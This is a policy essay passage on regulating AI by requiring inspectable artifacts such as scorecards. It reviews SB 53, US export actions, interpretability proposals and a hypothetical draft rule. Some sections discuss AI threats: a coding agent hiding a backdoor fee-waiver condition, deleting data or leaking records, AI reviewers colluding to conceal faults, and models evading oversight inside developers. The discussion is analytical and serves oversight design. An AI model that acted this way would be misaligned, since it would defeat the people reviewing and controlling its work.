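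California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Section 22757.12 does not mention interpretability, but a developer that promised in its framework to examine a model's internal workings before release would have to do so. Large developers that break their own frameworks face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025).

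The US framework comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. Developers of the strongest models can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

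Ten days later, the Commerce Department banned non-US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of US companies, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner 2026) argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) said in October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

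The export controls are good evidence that a government can get a frontier model withdrawn within a day, at least if the developer is under its jurisdiction and cooperates. But they give little reason to think companies could plan for such a rule. The law professor Rozenshtein calls the letter that imposed them "standardless". By contrast, a bank that wants the ECB to approve a capital model can read in advance what the ECB expects.

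### Rudin's two rules

Rudin has proposed two rules about the models themselves. Under the first, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed as well. In a Senate statement, Rudin proposed applying this rule to at least bail and parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. The second, weaker rule would require a company that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

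COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, would probably fail the first rule in at least one place. It uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin compares it with a three-rule model that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The short model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two models have similar error rates on the Florida data. A defence lawyer can also see that the short model treats young men differently from young women, and can challenge that.

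The effect of the first rule depends heavily on how a legislature words it. Rudin's 2018 paper refers to cases where an equally good interpretable model exists, while the Senate statement would ban a black box unless no such model "can be constructed". Under the paper's wording, a company could use a black box until someone built such a model, but under the Senate statement's, it might have to prove that none is possible, which would be very hard for a task with hundreds of inputs. The reporting rule avoids this problem but leaves the search for an interpretable model to a company that would prefer not to find one. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to make companies search carefully. She also suggests paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum instead of a fee for each use.

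Language models could make the search easier. An agency could use systems like those of Kumar and colleagues or Mahesh and colleagues to write a rival to any black box that a company wanted to sell. The agency could also let these systems run existing learning algorithms, since it would judge only the finished rules. A rival that does well on benchmark data might still do badly on a lender's own customers, so the agency would need to test it on realistic records.

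Rudin would allow exceptions for models that are 100% accurate and for results that people can easily check. The second exception would cover much of what people do with frontier models. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a cheaper flight can look up the fare.

### Amodei on when to require interpretability

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027 through examining its internal workings. He thought it was too early to require such examinations by law because nobody knew what companies should be required to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. SB 53 requires much of that disclosure, but not the part about interpretability.

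His reason for waiting is weaker for artifacts such as scorecards. A law could easily require that a reviewer be able to work out a scorecard's result by hand, and US insurance reviewers already ask insurers to show the full calculation for sample customers.

Amodei also cited mortgage lending as a case where opacity is a legal barrier to using AI, because lenders must explain their decisions. This is only partly right for the United States, where many lenders meet that duty with an explanation tool.

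By June 2026 he wanted the government to have more power. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he argued that it should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. His proposal resembles the FDA's review of medical devices, and a developer could pass the assessment with a black-box model that performed safely in tests.

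### Proofs for programs too long to read

Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI systems prove that each program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do, instead of relying on people to read the program. A short, well-understood program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

The weak point is the specification. If it requires only that a program return a list of numbers in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input. Most programmers would spot this omission, but few people could write down everything that a program for managing hospital admissions must never do. Even the properties that experts proposed for aircraft collision avoidance conflicted with the official tables.

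Tegmark and Omohundro's policy is based on drug approval, which Just Security calls an imperfect comparison for frontier AI. Scientists can test a drug with a known formula, but a frontier model's behavior depends on further training, user input and the other systems it connects to. A fixed program written by a model is more like a drug, which is a reason to approve the program rather than the model.

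### A draft rule

A legislature could combine these proposals with parts of the older laws. The following draft is hypothetical, and its numbers are only illustrations.

| Clause | Draft | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Covered uses | Only an inspectable artifact may decide on credit, insurance prices, bail or public benefits, or control safety-critical equipment. Advice counts as a decision if people nearly always follow it. | SCHUFA judgment |
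| Design | AI systems may write the artifact but may not take part in individual decisions. | ACAS X |
| Inspectable | The artifact must pass a size limit, a hand calculation and a timed review. | Sample calculations in US insurance filings |
| Reviewers | A reviewer chosen by the agency examines the artifact before use, and the company pays. | ECB approval of capital models |
| Frozen version | The company registers the exact file. Changes need a new review unless an approved plan covers them. | FDA change control plans |
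| Exceptions | The agency may allow a black box for two years if the best inspectable alternative is clearly worse. It may also accept a long artifact that a computer has fully checked against a specification. | Rudin's rules; Tegmark and Omohundro |
| Penalties | The agency can stop the use and fine the company up to 3% of turnover. | AI Act |

The definition of "inspectable" needs several tests, because any one of them would let through something that people cannot understand.

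The simplest size limit is a fixed one, such as 20 lines. In every set-up, at least half of Kumar and colleagues' finished models would have met it. The Duke team's credit model uses 23 facts, so it would have failed, even though it ranked applicants as well as boosted trees did. Rudin said in her Senate statement that newer algorithms have produced models for the same data that are as accurate as deep learning and fit on an index card. A strict limit might therefore reduce accuracy only a little there, though it could reduce it more elsewhere.

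A more flexible limit could use a formula from Rudin's 2018 paper, which chooses the model that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

Suppose the best three-line table misclassifies 30% of borrowers, the best six-line table 26% and the best 20-line table 24%. If λ is 0.01, each extra line has to reduce the error rate by at least 1 percentage point to justify its inclusion. Adding λ for each line to the error rate gives totals of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.44, so the lender would have to use the six-line table. If λ is 0.001, the totals are 0.303, 0.266 and 0.260, and the lender could use all 20 lines. The agency would set this penalty for complexity, and it could set a higher one for bail than for insurance.

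A reviewer would do the hand calculation for 20 real cases, with five minutes for each. The four-line scorecard takes a few seconds per case. A model with 500 trees and three tests in each needs up to 1,500 comparisons per case, which would take about two hours at five seconds each. The ACAS X table would pass the hand calculation but fail the size limit, because it has hundreds of millions of entries. It could be used only under the exception for artifacts that a computer has fully checked.

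The timed review would measure whether people notice mistakes. The agency would plant 20 faults in copies of the artifact, such as a line that adds points where it should subtract them, and give reviewers a day to find them. This matters because people who could see a simple model's formula in the apartment-price experiments were worse at correcting its large errors. Reviewers who found all 20 faults might still miss others, since reviewers who find only 86% of faults would get a perfect result about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

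### Applying it to a loan model

Suppose a bank asks a frontier model to design a scorecard from its past loans. The model can use any method while designing it, including deriving it from a black box, as the insurance researchers did with their surrogate GLMs. The finished scorecard is a table of 12 yes-or-no facts about the applicant. There are 4,096 possible combinations of answers, so a computer can list every possible decision, and a reviewer can read the 12 lines and ask why each one is there. If a line depends on the day of the week, the bank has to justify it or remove it.

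The bank then registers the file and uses only the table. The agency would also want a record of how the frontier model produced the table. Current US guidance on model risk would not require that record, because the guidance excludes generative AI.

The bank might ask for an exception, arguing that boosted trees would be better. In Zhao and Cochran's data, the trees beat a logistic regression by 1.8 percentage points at picking out the riskier of two borrowers. The bank could use the trees if the agency allowed exceptions for a gap of 1 percentage point, but if the agency required 2 points, the bank would have to use the regression, provided that it passed the inspection tests. With a 3% limit on predicted risk, the regression would approve about 2,500 fewer of every 100,000 applicants than the trees. A better interpretable model might close part of the gap, but the legislature would have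 to decide how many more refused loans to accept in exchange for being able to inspect the model.

A small bank with only 200 past defaults might not be able to measure such a gap reliably. A public body could run the comparison instead. Rudin notes that NIST, the US standards agency, already tests facial recognition algorithms that anyone can submit, and suggests extending the programme to other algorithms. NIST could test a bank's black box and competing interpretable models on loan records that none of the developers had seen.

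### Applying it to a coding agent

A coding agent is a frontier model that reads files, runs commands and edits software until it has finished a task. The agent would fail the draft's tests, although the programs it writes could pass them. Nobody can work out the agent's next command by hand, and it may respond differently to the same request on another day.

Suppose an agent writes a 15-line function that calculates late fees on loans. A reviewer can read it and work out some fees herself. If the function waived the fee whenever the account number left a remainder of 17 after division by 9,973, she would probably notice such a strange condition. A test of 1,000 random accounts would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

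Suppose the agent rewrites the bank's whole payment system in 50,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 250 hours to read it, and the same condition would be much easier to overlook. Many programs written by people would also exceed the size limit. The agency could require inspection or proof only for the parts that can do serious damage, such as the one that transfers money, just as aircraft certifiers already demand more where a failure would be more serious. The bank would then have to show that the rest of the system cannot interfere with those parts.

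The agent can also do harm before anyone has a program to review, for example by deleting a database or sending customer records to another company. To prevent this, the bank would have to confine it to a copy of the system with no outside connection and release only reviewed code, as Segerie and Gédéon propose for powerful coding models. This is feasible for writing a new function, but it would rule out many jobs companies want agents to do, such as repairing a live system at night.

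### Gaming the definition

A company could hide a black-box model behind a simple artifact, much as an insurer can put an opaque vendor score in a readable tariff. It could also split a large model into a thousand small tables. The agency can prevent both by counting everything the artifact uses as part of the artifact, and by requiring reviewers to start their hand calculations from recorded facts.

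A loan officer who approves whatever a black-box model recommends is harder to deal with. The draft's clause on advice covers this case, but to enforce it, the agency would need records of how often officers disagree with the model. A bank could make those records misleading by telling its officers to disagree occasionally in cases that don't matter.

### Uses with no simple equivalent

No known interpretable model can replace the complex ones used for conversation, translation and many kinds of image analysis. Rudin largely accepts this. She writes that computer vision and language generation benefit from very complex models, and her Senate proposal covers only tabular data. She also warns that an overly broad mandate could discourage companies from working on useful applications.

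The draft's list of covered uses limits this drawback, but it also makes the rule less important for frontier AI. Lenders and insurers can usually do without a frontier model, and many already use regressions. If a legislature added conversation or medical images to the list, companies would need so many exceptions that the agency would mostly be reviewing performance tests, as the FDA does.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

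AI systems can write artifacts much faster than people can review them. If agents produced 50,000 lines of covered code a day, an agency would need about 42 reviewers, each reading 200 lines an hour for six hours a day. For comparison, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise all general-purpose models in the EU.

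The agency could charge for each review, so that companies submit only what they intend to use. It could also approve one table for many companies, much as US states share the results of insurance model reviews. These measures would probably be enough for scorecards, because a lender needs only a few, but they would not be enough for software, which changes constantly.

AI reviewers would be faster, but a copy of the model that wrote a program might miss the same faults or help conceal them. Samwald and colleagues list collusion between AI models as a possible source of risk. The agency could test AI reviewers with planted faults too. The test would be convincing only if the faults were as well hidden as those a frontier model could devise, and people may not be able to write such faults without help from another frontier model.

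### Use inside the developer's own company

A rule about deployment could miss the most powerful models, because a developer can use them internally before releasing them. An unreleased model might write the training code for its successor. Even the proposal to deploy only artifacts still involves running a frontier model, which may have access to valuable systems.

SB 53 already covers part of this problem by requiring large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The US framework, by contrast, concerns access to models before developers share them with others.

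The draft could count internal use as deployment whenever a model's output takes effect without review. A developer would then have to review training code written by an agent before running it. This would slow research, so developers would have a strong reason to resist the requirement. It would also be hard to enforce from outside. The agency would depend on company records and whistleblowers, for whom the AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool.

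### Foreign deployment

Companies and governments abroad could ignore the rule. The US framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, and a consultant quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the framework was never the right tool for advanced Chinese ones. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

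A rule about uses is easier to enforce than a rule about models when models can be downloaded from abroad. A US lender that downloaded a Chinese model would still need an inspectable scorecard, just as it must give accurate reasons for refusing a loan no matter who built its software. But the rule would not affect a criminal abroad who used the same model to attack the lender's computers. Foreign companies that used agents freely might also gain an advantage over domestic companies, especially in software development, where the draft would impose its largest costs.

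### Which catastrophic risks it would cover

The EU code of practice names four systemic risks that developers must always consider. The draft would do something about two of them.

| Risk | What the draft could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Almost nothing | People who ask a model to help them make a weapon |
| Loss of control | AI systems running covered equipment or decisions directly | A model that evades control inside its developer's company, or while doing work the draft does not cover |
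| Cyberattacks | Some hidden flaws in software that reviewers inspect | Attackers who use a model to find flaws in other software |
| Large-scale manipulation | Almost nothing | Persuasive chatbots and AI-written propaganda |

A readability requirement would not prevent AI from helping people make weapons, because the instructions for making a nerve agent may be perfectly clear. Reviewers would have to judge whether the content was dangerous, which requires different expertise and different rules.

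The draft would be most useful against loss of control. If a frontier model has written a fixed table for a power station, it cannot change the table later, and operators who stop trusting the model can shut it down and keep using the table. This protection fails if the model put a fault in the table at the start and the reviewers missed it.

Reviewing artifacts one at a time could also miss a fault that many of them share. If the same frontier model designed scorecards for a thousand lenders, all of them might underestimate the risk of the same kind of loan. Each scorecard could look reasonable to its reviewer, and the lenders would all discover the mistake in the next recession. To catch it earlier, the agency would have to record which model designed each artifact and test the artifacts as a group.
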